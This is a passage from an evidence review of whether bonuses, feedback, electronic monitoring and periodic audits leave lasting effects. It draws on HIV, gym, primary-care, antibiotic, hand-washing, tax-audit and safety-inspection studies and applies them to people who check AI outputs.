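A simpler explanation is that going to the clinic costs money. A *Systematic review* of person-centred HIV care in sub-Saharan Africa describes an earlier Tanzanian trial by Fahey and colleagues, in which monthly payments were partly meant to cover transport, food and lost wages. The smaller payment added 10 percentage points to the share of patients who stayed in care with the virus suppressed, and the larger added 13, but the difference between the two was not significant. If $10 pays for the bus, a patient who can't otherwise afford the fare will be unable to pay it in the seventh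 month, after the payments end, however much they want to go. Similarly, if a bonus scheme gives overseers extra time to check, they may still want to check carefully after it ends but have deadlines that don't allow it.

### How far the results apply to overseers

Patients have a strong personal reason to continue after payments end. HIV medicine keeps them alive, and people who quit smoking or start to exercise gain years of better health. Yet in Tanzania, the patients who had been paid did not keep their lead, even though their own survival was at stake. When an overseer catches an error, most of the benefit goes to the employer, a customer or a patient, so it would be surprising if overseers did better on motivation alone.

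Quitting smoking has the best evidence of persistence after payments end, but it is the behaviour least like checking AI outputs. Cravings usually fade after someone quits, so a payment that gets a smoker through the first few months can make it easier to stay off cigarettes afterwards. Taking a pill does not get much easier with time, but like hand washing, it is simple enough to become a habit. Practice may speed up checking, but the five-hundredth output can be as difficult to check as the first, and boredom may make people less willing to do it.

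Exercising at a gym is closer to overseeing AI, because it takes fresh effort every time. However, gym records, like approval logs, do not show effort. Acland and Levy told participants to exercise for at least 30 minutes but could not see whether anyone did. Careful reading is harder to keep up than attendance, so if gym visits mostly disappear within two months, an employer should not expect careful reading to last longer.

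Overseers have some advantages over patients and gym members. They are already at work when a task arrives, so they don't have to remember to go anywhere or pay for transport. They may also get far more practice, since a developer may see more approval prompts in a day than a student makes gym visits in a paid month. After the bonus ends, the employer can still require overseers to check the AI's work, whereas nobody required the students to keep exercising. These advantages might increase the share of the improvement that lasts, though trials with patients or gym members can't show by how much.

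In both of Charness and Gneezy's studies, the lasting gain in gym attendance came entirely from people who had seldom gone before. If overseers are similar, a temporary bonus is most likely to have a lasting effect when paid to a developer who approves nearly everything without checking it.

An employer should also expect a weaker response than the trials found, because trial participants had agreed to take part, and a bonus scheme for a whole team of overseers will include people who would not have volunteered. Royer and colleagues later offered payments to employees who had ignored the survey used to recruit the other participants. These employees worked in the same building and could use the same gym, but the payments had little effect on them.

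## What happens when professionals lose bonuses, feedback or electronic monitoring

Doctors and nurses have more in common with AI overseers than patients and gym members do. They are trained for the work, and their employers expect them to do it whether or not anyone pays extra. They also repeat the same small precautions all day, mostly for someone else's benefit. A nurse who cleans her hands to protect a patient will rarely find out whether it made a difference.

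The comparison is still generous to overseers, because remembering to order a blood test takes less judgement than checking an AI's answer.

### Bonuses for screening and routine care

Kaiser Permanente is an American organisation that insures patients and treats them. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) studied four measures of quality at 35 of its facilities in northern California, using records of 2.5 million adults. Kaiser had paid for good results on these measures, then stopped paying for two of them: screening diabetic patients for eye damage and screening women for cervical cancer. The eye-screening payment had lasted five years, according to the review *Characterization and effectiveness of pay-for-performance in ophthalmology*. After the payments stopped, eye screening fell by about 3% a year and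 cervical screening by 1.6% a year, and the losses exceeded what the facilities had gained during the payments.

Lester told Managed Care, in *Removing incentives makes docs screen less*, that Kaiser's incentive money had gone to the organisation and not to individual physicians, so no doctor lost a personal bonus. This may be why screening declined year by year instead of dropping at once. Without a target to meet, managers might gradually let reminder letters and extra appointments lapse, while each doctor works much as before.

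British family doctors, whose own income was at stake, reacted faster. In 2004 the National Health Service (NHS) began to pay practices for their results on more than 150 measures, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, put the payments at 20–25% of a practice's income. Doctors own most of these practices, so the money went to the people who decided how practices spent their time.

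In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for many of the measures. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 of them, along with six that the NHS still paid for, at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Within a year, performance on all 12 had fallen below the earlier trend, and it was still significantly lower after three years. Performance on the six paid measures changed little.

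### Less care or less typing

The size of the fall depended heavily on how the information got into the patient's record. The first-year figures below come from Minchin and colleagues, and the third-year figures come from *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018).

| Measure | How it enters the record | Change after one year | Change after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
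| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | Staff type it in | −62.3 points | −71.6 points |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | Automatically | −12.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Cholesterol control in patients with heart disease | Automatically | −10.7 points | −10.1 points |

In the records, a doctor who still gives the advice but no longer writes it down looks the same as one who has stopped giving it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a fall of 12 points in thyroid testing almost certainly means that fewer patients had the test. Minchin and colleagues therefore treat the smaller falls as real changes in care and are more cautious about the very large ones. But real losses can also be large, as with blood-sugar testing among people with serious mental illness, which was down 37.5 points after three years.

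Some of the recorded improvement may not have been real. Ho, Mercer and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target. When payments for such readings end, the record gets worse even if patients' blood pressure stays the same.

An employer who pays overseers to tick a box saying "I checked the source" would have the same difficulty. The ticks would probably disappear after the payment ended, and the employer couldn't tell whether the overseers had stopped checking or had never checked. An automatic log of which documents the overseers opened would be more like a laboratory result, though it still wouldn't show whether anyone read them.

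### Scotland drops the whole scheme

The 12 measures the NHS dropped in England tended to be ones on which performance was already high and stable, or which it considered less important. Doctors may have taken the choice as a sign that this care mattered less. Scotland is a better test because it abolished the entire scheme in April 2016, to reduce paperwork, while England kept it. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared the two countries on 16 measures.

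After one year, Scotland's performance had fallen relative to England's on 12 of the 16 measures, and after three years it was still significantly behind on ten. By then the gap was 40.2 percentage points for recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness and 22.8 points for foot checks for diabetic patients. For blood pressure control, it was 12.7 to 18.5 points in five groups of patients, but some of this reflects missing readings, because a patient with no recent reading counts as uncontrolled. Several gaps were still growing, including the one for foot checks, which had been 13.8 points after the first year.

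Morales and colleagues found that two kinds of treatment held up. After three years, the countries did not differ significantly in flu vaccination or in the use of drugs that prevent blood clots in heart patients. An obvious explanation for the drug result is that patients usually stay on a repeat prescription until someone changes it, much as employees stay in a savings plan that enrols them automatically. This doesn't explain the vaccination result, because vaccination takes a new effort every winter.

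An earlier British study, which appears to contradict these results, found no decline by 2012 in eight measures that lost their payments in 2006. But Morales and colleagues point out that practices could still earn money indirectly for seven of the eight. For instance, practices were no longer paid for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they were paid for controlling it, which they couldn't demonstrate without measuring it.

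### Did the British payments leave anything behind?

Ho, Mercer and colleagues compared gains and losses on 14 groups of measures that had data for both. The median gain was 3.8 points one year after payments began and 1.4 points after three years. The median loss after payments ended was 3.9 points at both follow-ups, so none of the gain on a typical measure seems to have lasted.

It is less clear whether care ended up worse than it would have been without the scheme. The loss of 3.9 points was larger than the estimated gain of 1.4, but the true gain may have been larger than estimated, and the later loss may simply have cancelled it. Care was already improving before 2004, and the researchers counted as a gain only the improvement beyond that trend. The trend probably overstates what practices would have achieved without payment, because performance can't keep rising at the same rate as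 it approaches 100%.

The reviewers also distinguish tasks a doctor can fit into any consultation, such as taking blood pressure, from those that usually need separate arrangements, such as eye screening or foot examinations. The second group improved most when payments began, by a median of 24.3 points in the first year, and declined most when they ended, by 36.6 points. The two figures cover different sets of measures, and poor recording inflates some of the losses. Careful checking of AI output probably belongs in the second group, because overseers have to set aside time for it.

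Most of this evidence comes from records rather than experiments, but there is good reason to think the payments themselves mattered. Recording of body mass index among people with serious mental illness dropped immediately when the payment for it ended. In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024) also studied what happened after the NHS restored that payment, and they take the whole pattern as evidence of cause and effect. Coincidence is less plausible when an incentive has both stopped and restarted.

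In two randomised trials mentioned by Ho, Mercer and colleagues, one on treating high blood pressure in the United States and one on chlamydia testing in Australia, improvements also did not last after the payments ended. *Can preventive care activities in general practice be sustained*, the protocol for an Australian chlamydia trial, describes the trial as the first randomised test of removing both payments and feedback from family doctors. According to the protocol, feedback can change what doctors do, but no randomised trial had shown what happens when it stops.

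### Antibiotic prescribing after feedback stops

Feedback might teach clinicians something that stays with them, and it doesn't threaten their income. Two American trials of antibiotic prescribing followed clinicians after feedback ended and had different results. Software in both trials recorded each prescription as the clinician wrote it, so forgotten paperwork is less of a problem than in the British scheme.

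Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Optimal Antibiotic Use Wanes Without Clinician Feedback* describes the first trial, by Jeffrey Gerber and colleagues. The researchers wanted doctors to prescribe fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance when overused. They gave nine children's practices education, regular audits of their prescribing and feedback on the results, and gave nine other practices nothing. They then stopped the audits and feedback and tracked prescribing for another 18 months.

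| Broad-spectrum share of prescribing | Before | With feedback | After feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices with feedback | 26.8% | 14.3% | 27.9% |
| Control practices | 28.4% | 22.6% | 30.2% |

Prescribing in the feedback group ended slightly above its starting level, but the control practices also ended above theirs without having lost any feedback. Something other than a rebound must therefore have pushed prescribing up in both groups. After adjusting for the initial 1.6-point gap between the groups, feedback lowered prescribing by 6.7 points while it lasted and by 0.7 points afterwards. About 10% of the effect remained, and with only nine practices in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

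The second trial, by Linder and colleagues, compared three ways of discouraging antibiotics for adults with colds, flu and other respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results. The researchers assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of the methods, or to none, for 18 months:

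- **Suggested alternatives:** the records software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** the software asked clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers.

| Unnecessary prescribing | When the methods ended | 12 months later | Lead over controls | Retained share |
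|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4, then 5.5 points | 59% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8, then 3.0 points | 44% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1, then 1.6 points | 20% |

These retained shares are rough because they ignore initial differences between the groups and don't account for clinicians who received more than one method. Linder and colleagues adjusted for exposure to the other methods and found that only peer comparison still had a significant effect after a year. The 44% for suggested alternatives means little, since that method had not significantly outperformed the control group during the trial either.

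The peer-comparison group's lead narrowed mostly because the control group improved by 2.4 points. Clinicians who had received the emails worsened by only 1.5 points, so an employer who looked at them alone would conclude that almost all of their improvement had lasted.

### Why peer comparison may have lasted longer

Accountable justification makes the unwanted choice more work because doctors must give a reason for prescribing. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers similarly rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type a replacement for each one they rejected. Once the software no longer requires a reason, prescribing is as easy as before, and the pay models would predict the relapse. Peer comparison shows doctors how their prescribing compares with their colleagues', which they can remember after the emails end.

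Linder and colleagues offer two explanations. Careful prescribing may have become part of how these doctors saw themselves. Alternatively, they may have quickly noticed that the prompts in their software had disappeared, whereas the end of a monthly email was easier to miss. The difference matters for AI oversight because a changed self-image could survive an announcement that the emails had ended, but if doctors hadn't noticed the emails stop, the announcement would remove much of the effect.

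Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved in the trial, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and that nobody wants to be a low performer. Competitiveness would explain why the emails worked, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the effect lasted, because doctors have no ranking to worry about once the comparisons stop.

Later evidence on feedback is mixed but somewhat more encouraging than Gerber's result. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 35.2% of visits before monthly peer comparison, 23.0% during it and 28.9% over the 14 months after it stopped. They kept about half of the improvement, but the study had no control group, so some of that could be a general decline in prescribing. *Targeting Overtreatment of Asymptomatic Bacteriuria in the Emergency Department* reports that antibiotic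 use in a Barcelona emergency department rose again after a programme of education and audits ended but stayed below its starting level, though the follow-up lasted only three months.

The best result came from a randomised trial in rural China. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* reports that doctors largely kept their improvement for 12 months after the trial's activities ended. The programme combined guidelines with meetings where doctors reviewed each other's prescribing. It also taught them how to explain to parents why a child didn't need antibiotics, a skill they could still use after the programme ended. But the follow-up covers only one county, and the researchers expect the improvement to decline without further work.

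Peer comparison would be harder to use with AI overseers than with prescribers, because unnecessary prescriptions appear in the records and missed AI errors usually don't. An employer could instead plant errors and compare how many each person catches.

### Badges that recorded who washed their hands

The closest parallel to electronically monitoring AI overseers comes from hospitals that tracked hand washing. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) analysed three and a half years of data from 71 units at 42 hospitals. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded whether they used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when they should have. The data covered over 20 million such occasions, and managers could see each person's record. Hospitals adopted the system at different times, so the researchers could separate its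 effect from general trends in hygiene.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily dispenser use per bed rose from 28.4 before tracking to 46 when it began, an increase of 62%. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then slowly declined while monitoring continued. After three years it was back at the first month's level, still far above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that the whole improvement would disappear after about ten years of such decline. This estimate extrapolates from a short period, and because hospitals joined over three years, only the earliest to join could contribute data for the final months.

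*Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*, a 2016 article in RFID Journal, reports that 12 units at nine hospitals later stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when their budgets ran out. The researchers' conference summary gives the number as nine units. Either way, the evidence on withdrawal comes from a small fraction of the 71 units. Staats said in an interview for the article that monitoring alone is no substitute for committed leadership.

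After monitoring ended in these units, hand washing fell below its level before monitoring began. The timing makes it unlikely that this was just the slow decline seen elsewhere, because hand washing in the average unit was still improving after one year. Something about the withdrawal, or about the hospitals that chose it, probably contributed to the drop.

### How the researchers measured hand washing without badges

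ECRI's *Evaluation* (2018) explains that when staff wear badges, the system divides the number of times they washed their hands by the number of times they should have. Without badges, it can't detect when a caregiver enters a room, so it can't count the times staff should have washed. Some hospitals left the dispenser sensors running, and the researchers compared total dispenser use per bed instead.

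That measure can change for reasons unrelated to how careful people are. A half-empty ward has the same number of beds but needs less hand washing, and fewer staff or visitors would also lower the count. This is a serious possibility because a hospital that has run out of money for badges may well have cut other things.

Sources also differ on the size of the fall. UCLA Anderson Review reports 35 uses per bed per day before monitoring and 28.4 after it ended, a drop of 19%. RFID Journal puts compliance in these units at about 46% before and 44% after, with an average of 55% while hospitals had the system. On those figures, the retained share of the improvement is −2/9, or about −22%, but a change in patient numbers could explain a drop of two points.

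The measured starting level may also have been higher than normal. Proventix, the company that makes the system, recommends first recording dispenser use for a while without tracking individuals. Staff who saw the equipment being installed may have expected to be tracked and begun washing their hands more, as households in West Bengal did when they knew monitoring would begin soon. Hand washing could then have returned to normal after the badges came off but appeared to fall below normal.

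### Was it crowding-out?

The researchers suspected crowding-out before they saw the result. One of them, Hengchen Dai, told Washington University in St. Louis that fear of penalties may have replaced caregivers' own motivation, so neither remained when the monitoring ended (*What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*). She added that they had no data on the underlying psychology.

One of the researchers' own findings doesn't fit easily with the explanation that surveillance displaces people's own motivation. According to the 2017 version of *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, units where staff already washed their hands more often improved more under monitoring, though they would have had the most motivation to lose. They may have lost it, with the badges more than making up for the loss until they were removed. Testing this would mean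 checking whether the same units fell furthest after monitoring ended, but a dozen units are too few to show that.

Staff may also have washed their hands less because they took the removal of the badges as a sign that management no longer cared about hand washing. Their beliefs about their employer would then have changed, much as parents in Haifa learned how little lateness cost them, but their personal motivation need not have fallen. Hospitals may also have ended other measures at the same time. Proventix advised its customers to combine the badges with feedback, goals, competition and rewards, but the researchers did not know which hospitals did so or whether they continued.

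Crowding-out is therefore one of several plausible explanations. It is clearer that about a year of monitoring did not leave a lasting increase in hand washing. This is discouraging because hand washing gives people so much practice. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that a nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash in a 12-hour shift. For developers who approve dozens of AI actions a day, repetition alone may not be enough to make careful checking permanent.

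Families in West Bengal kept washing their hands for months after their monitoring ended, but they washed at one fixed time of day to protect their own children. Hospital staff wash at irregular moments, often in a hurry, to protect patients they may never see again. AI overseers are more like the hospital staff, both in the timing of their work and in whom it protects.

### A surgical department that stopped discussing its data

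Monitoring can also continue after feedback stops. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed 19 doctors and 53 nurses in a surgical department, where an electronic system recorded hand washing throughout 2019 and 2020. Compliance was 58% at first, while management held meetings to present the data. It fell to 46% after the meetings stopped, and then to 34% during the pandemic.

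The study had no control department, and it compares later periods with the period of the meetings rather than the time before them, so the share of the improvement that lasted can't be calculated from these figures. The pandemic disrupted hospital work, which makes the last figure especially hard to interpret. One of the researchers worked for the company behind the monitoring system, and that company has an interest in showing that hospitals need continued attention to their data. Even so, the 12-point fall before the pandemic happened while the sensors were still recording. An employer that logs how overseers handle AI output but never discusses the logs with them may get little benefit from the logging.

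The table lists the main studies. "Remained" refers to the effect on the recorded measure. For the British payments, that effect includes changes in record-keeping.

| Scheme | Length in force | Follow-up after it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for eye screening, Lester and colleagues | 5 years | 4 years | Nothing; the losses exceeded the gains |
| Payments for 12 measures in England, Minchin and colleagues | Up to 10 years | 3 years | All 12 measures below trend |
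| Payments in Scotland, Morales and colleagues | Up to 12 years | 3 years | 10 of 16 measures significantly behind England |
| Prescribing feedback, Gerber and colleagues | About 1 year | 18 months | About 10% |
| Peer comparison, Linder and colleagues | 18 months | 12 months | About 59% |
| Accountable justification, Linder and colleagues | 18 months | 12 months | About 20%, not significant |
| Hand-washing badges, Staats and colleagues | Typically about 1 year | Varied by unit | Nothing; use fell below the starting level |
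| Meetings about hand-washing data, surgical department | Some months from January 2019 | Until December 2020 | Unknown; compliance fell from 58% to 46%, then 34% |

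## How people behave between periodic evaluations

Yearly tests and audit weeks recur, whereas monitoring ends when a hospital removes the badges that track hand-washing. People who expect another evaluation may stay careful in between or relax until it is due. Their behavior depends largely on how likely they think it is that someone is evaluating them at that moment.

### The chance of an evaluation today

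Suppose that skipping the checks for a day saves an overseer effort worth 1 unit, and that getting caught brings a penalty equivalent to 20 units, perhaps a reprimand or a lost promotion. If the overseer thinks the chance of an evaluation that day is *p*, the expected penalty for skipping is 20*p*. Checking is worth the effort only when 20*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 5%.

Suppose the employer can evaluate on only 12 of the year's 240 working days. If everyone knows the dates, *p*, the chance of evaluation on a given day, is 100% on those 12 days and zero on the rest, so the overseer works carefully for 5% of the year. If the employer picks the dates at random and keeps them secret, *p* is 12/240 every day, or 5%, which is the break-even point. One more evaluation or a slightly larger penalty would then make checking worthwhile for the overseer all year.

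Random timing can also reduce careful work. With six secret evaluations, the chance of being evaluated on a given day would be 2.5%, too low to make checking worthwhile on any day. Announcing them would at least make people careful on those six days. An employer who can run very few evaluations may do better to announce them for the days when an error would do the most harm.

If an employer spreads twelve evaluations randomly over 240 working days, each day has a 5% chance of a visit, but an overseer who keeps count can make a better estimate. If evaluators have come eight times by day 120, the daily chance for the rest of the year averages 3.3%. If they have come only four times, it averages 6.7%. After the twelfth visit, an overseer who knows the quota can safely stop checking the AI's work until January. On average, that visit comes about three and a half working weeks before the end of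 the year. The employer could instead roll a twenty-sided die every morning and evaluate only on a 20, so that nobody could use past visits to predict future ones. The number of evaluations would then vary, from about 6 to 18 in most years.

All of this assumes that overseers can't tell when they are being evaluated. If they can see the evaluator, *p*, the chance of being evaluated, rises to 100% when the evaluator arrives and falls to zero when the evaluator leaves, so a random timetable does little to maintain the quality of their work between visits.

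### An hour of clean hands

Hospital staff can usually spot the auditors who watch them wash their hands. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) measured how long the auditors' influence lasts on two transplant wards in Toronto. Electronic sensors counted every use of a dispenser during and between auditors' hour-long visits. In the room nearest the auditor, staff cleaned their hands 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 times when no auditor was present. The increase was smaller further away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

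*Keeping an Eye on Hand Hygiene* (2020), an article from UHN, the hospital network that ran the study, says the auditors came at random times. Staff washed their hands about 80% of the times they should have when an auditor was present, and 40% when no auditor was there. Random visits did not keep behaviour steady, because staff could respond to the auditor's presence rather than to the chance of a visit.

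*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) reports an even sharper drop in a German intensive care unit. A trained student openly watched two rooms on ten mornings, while dispensers recorded every use. Between seven and eight o'clock, staff disinfected their hands 2.56 times per patient when the student was there and 1.37 times on other days. The rate returned to normal as soon as a session ended. Staff followed 70% of the hygiene rules under observation, and the researchers estimate that they followed 53% the rest of the time. That estimate may be too high. Over the full sessions, staff disinfected their hands an average of 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 times without, a third less, which would put everyday adherence at about 47%.

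Staff used almost the same amount of disinfectant each time, whether or not anyone was watching. Rahe and colleagues conclude that the staff knew exactly what to do and did it when it mattered, so more training would probably not help.

The size of the effect varies widely. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, a review of nine studies, reports differences ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%. Only two of the nine estimated how long the effect lasted, and in both it was short-lived.

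A longer evaluation may have a longer effect. *Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system on hand hygiene* (2019) describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto that monitored its staff for four weeks at a time, in October 2016, April 2017 and October 2017. Counters on the dispensers kept running between these periods. Dispenser use rose each time, then took several weeks to fall, rather than an hour. Four weeks of practice may have built up some habit, though without a comparison unit it's hard to rule out other causes. Still, a unit on this schedule spends 22 of every 26 weeks without monitoring, and the researchers accept weaker hand hygiene in those weeks as a trade-off.

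### Fewer deaths in inspection weeks

Hospital staff may change more than their hand washing when inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends surveyors without warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used data on 1.7 million admissions to 1,984 hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

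Among patients admitted in a survey week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true differences could be close to zero. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, 99.5% of the shuffles produced a smaller fall in deaths than the real dates did.

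It is unclear what staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly, nor did the length of patients' stays. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths by being as vigilant all year. That assumes staff can sustain it, but a week on high alert may depend on cancelled meetings and senior doctors staying late, which no hospital could keep up all year.

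Hospital staff can also partly predict these unannounced visits. They come every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*, so staff can relax for a year and a half after each one. If the next visit is equally likely to fall in any month of the window that follows, the chance of a visit is 1 in 18 in the first month, 1 in 6 after another year without one, and a certainty in the last month. An employer who promises one surprise test of its overseers every calendar year creates the same pattern over a shorter period.

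### Taxpayers in the years after an audit

Some evaluations affect behaviour for years. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) studied more than 53,000 individual tax returns that the British tax authority had selected at random for audit. They compared these taxpayers with others whom the authority could have selected. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years, but the difference had almost disappeared by the eighth year. The additional reported tax totalled £1,230 per audit over five years, compared with about £830 that the average audit recovered directly.

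After a tax audit, only people whose returns contained errors changed their behavior, whether or not they had to pay a penalty. An audit alone was therefore not enough to make people more careful.

Advani and colleagues tested three explanations. If the audit had changed what people believed about the penalty, the effect should have been permanent. If it had made another audit seem more likely, the effect should have faded equally for every kind of income. But the increase in reported pension income was still at about 80% of its peak six years later, while the increases in self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared within three. They therefore favour the third explanation, that the audit gave the tax authority information. Once the authority knows the size of someone's pension, a lower figure the next year looks suspicious. A fall in self-employment income might be genuine,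 so an old audit is little help in judging it.

The estimates for each kind of income are noisy, so the researchers also looked at people with two kinds of income. The effect faded less for the steadier kind in eight of ten pairings. They put the probability of such a result by chance at 5.5%, but the ten pairings reuse the same five kinds of income. If the effect had faded across those five in random order, the probability would be about 12%. The explanation is plausible and fits the lack of response among people with correct returns, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the effect lasted.

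People may also learn from an audit, and those who now understand which expenses they can deduct need less threat of another audit to comply. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, studied random audits of self-employed people, using auditors' judgements of whether each person had meant to comply. Those who had made mistakes through inattention or misunderstanding complied better afterwards. Over five years, their extra tax came to 340% of what the audits had uncovered.

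An evaluation can also make later behaviour worse. In some laboratory experiments, people report less income just after an audit, apparently because they think another one so soon is unlikely. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in craters because they believed no second shell would land there. An overseer who faces exactly 12 evaluations a year would be right to think another is less likely after each one, since fewer remain for the rest of the year. Advani and colleagues found no bomb-crater effect among British taxpayers.

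American results are more mixed. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared audited self-employed people with similar unaudited ones. Reported tax rose by an average of 42% over two years after in-person audits that began before the next return was due. After postal audits that began at the same stage, it fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. It rose by 26% after postal audits that began later.

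People were not chosen at random for these audits, and the researchers can't explain why the early postal ones backfired. Many people may hardly notice a postal audit, since most of those audited by post said in an earlier survey that they had never been audited, but that would apply to the later postal audits too. Postal audits are still attractive because they cost $564 each, compared with $6,418 in person. An employer choosing between an automated quiz and an hour with a reviewer would face a similar trade-off.

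### Fewer injuries after safety inspections

Surprise safety inspections also seem to have lasting effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%. A Department of Labor review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had picked and had to assemble the comparison group themselves.

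In one federal programme, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used software to choose at random which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

The analysis the researchers planned in advance gave a smaller figure. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a 3% reduction in injuries over four years at workplaces chosen for inspection, or 4% at those actually inspected. Neither result quite reached statistical significance. Inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within a few years, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Inspections probably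 prevent injuries for several years, but perhaps fewer injuries than the headline figure suggests.

Employers also reported their own injuries to OSHA, and an inspected firm might record fewer injuries to avoid another visit. This is less of a concern for the Californian study because it used compensation claims.

OSHA inspections produce more lasting changes than hand-washing audits do. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, an inspector walks through the site, discusses any violations with the managers and may explain how to run a better safety programme. OSHA often reduces the fine if the firm fixes the problem immediately. A guard fitted to a machine keeps protecting workers even if nobody expects the inspector to return.

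Repairs can't be the whole explanation, though. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* reports that one inspection also lowered the rate of serious injuries by 2.2% over four years at the same company's other sites, which the inspector had not visited. Managers may have warned each other about a hazard or concluded that their own site could be inspected next.

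### What an evaluation leaves behind

| Evaluation | What it can leave behind | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour hand-washing audit, Vaisman and colleagues | A compliance figure for the ward | Gone after the first hour |
| Four weeks of electronic monitoring, Toronto rehabilitation unit | Some practice | Several weeks |
| Accreditation visit, Barnett and colleagues | A report, possibly with citations | Higher survival in the survey week only |
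| Random tax audit, Advani and colleagues | A record of true income | At least five years, if the audit found errors |
| Random safety inspection, Johnson and colleagues | Repairs, advice, a possible fine | Fewer injuries over five years |

In the model, an evaluation can have a lasting effect if it changes one of the model's three numbers. Repairs make careful work easier, so a lapse saves less. A reprimand can make people expect a larger penalty for a second lapse. Records raise *p*, the chance of getting caught. If a record raises that chance from 3% to 8% on an ordinary day, checking becomes worthwhile where it wasn't before, even though the employer carries out no more evaluations.

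Accreditation visits don't fit this neatly. They can end in citations that a hospital has to deal with, yet mortality returned to its usual level afterward. But Barnett and colleagues looked only three weeks past each visit, which is too soon for most repairs to have an effect. Their result shows that the extra vigilance ended, but it doesn't rule out a slower improvement in the hospital's equipment or procedures.

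Tests of AI overseers could give employers a record to compare with later work. Suppose an overseer rejects 30 of 500 outputs during an audit week, and the auditors confirm that nearly all 30 were wrong. If the same AI system then does the same work and the overseer rejects only 5 of the next 500 outputs, the employer has good reason to ask why. The record stops being useful when the AI or the work changes. An overseer could also keep the rejection rate up by rejecting outputs at random, so the employer would still have to examine some of the rejections.

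A test might also reveal a problem the employer can fix. For example, if overseers miss errors because the source document takes six clicks to open, the employer can display it next to the AI's output. But a test that everyone passes and that doesn't change the work will probably have no more lasting effect than an audit had on taxpayers with correct returns.

### What a yearly test or a pilot measures

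Test scores measure how well overseers can check when they know it matters, which may be much better than how well they usually check. Suppose overseers behave like the hospital staff in Toronto and catch 80% of the AI's errors on 12 announced test days but only 40% on the other 228 days. They would catch 42% over the year, while their employer's records would show 80%.

Pilots are even more misleading than periodic evaluations, because staff are being evaluated every day. They know that managers are studying the results, and often that the decision to adopt the AI depends on those results. If a company measures oversight during a three-month pilot and then stops, it has no data on how overseers behave when they aren't being evaluated. It should treat the pilot's catch rate as roughly the best it can expect from those overseers with that system.

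The size of the gap can also depend on who is watching. In the German intensive care unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded adherence of 80–85% over the years, while the student recorded 70%. Overseers would therefore probably perform further above their usual level if the head of department ran the test than if a junior colleague did.

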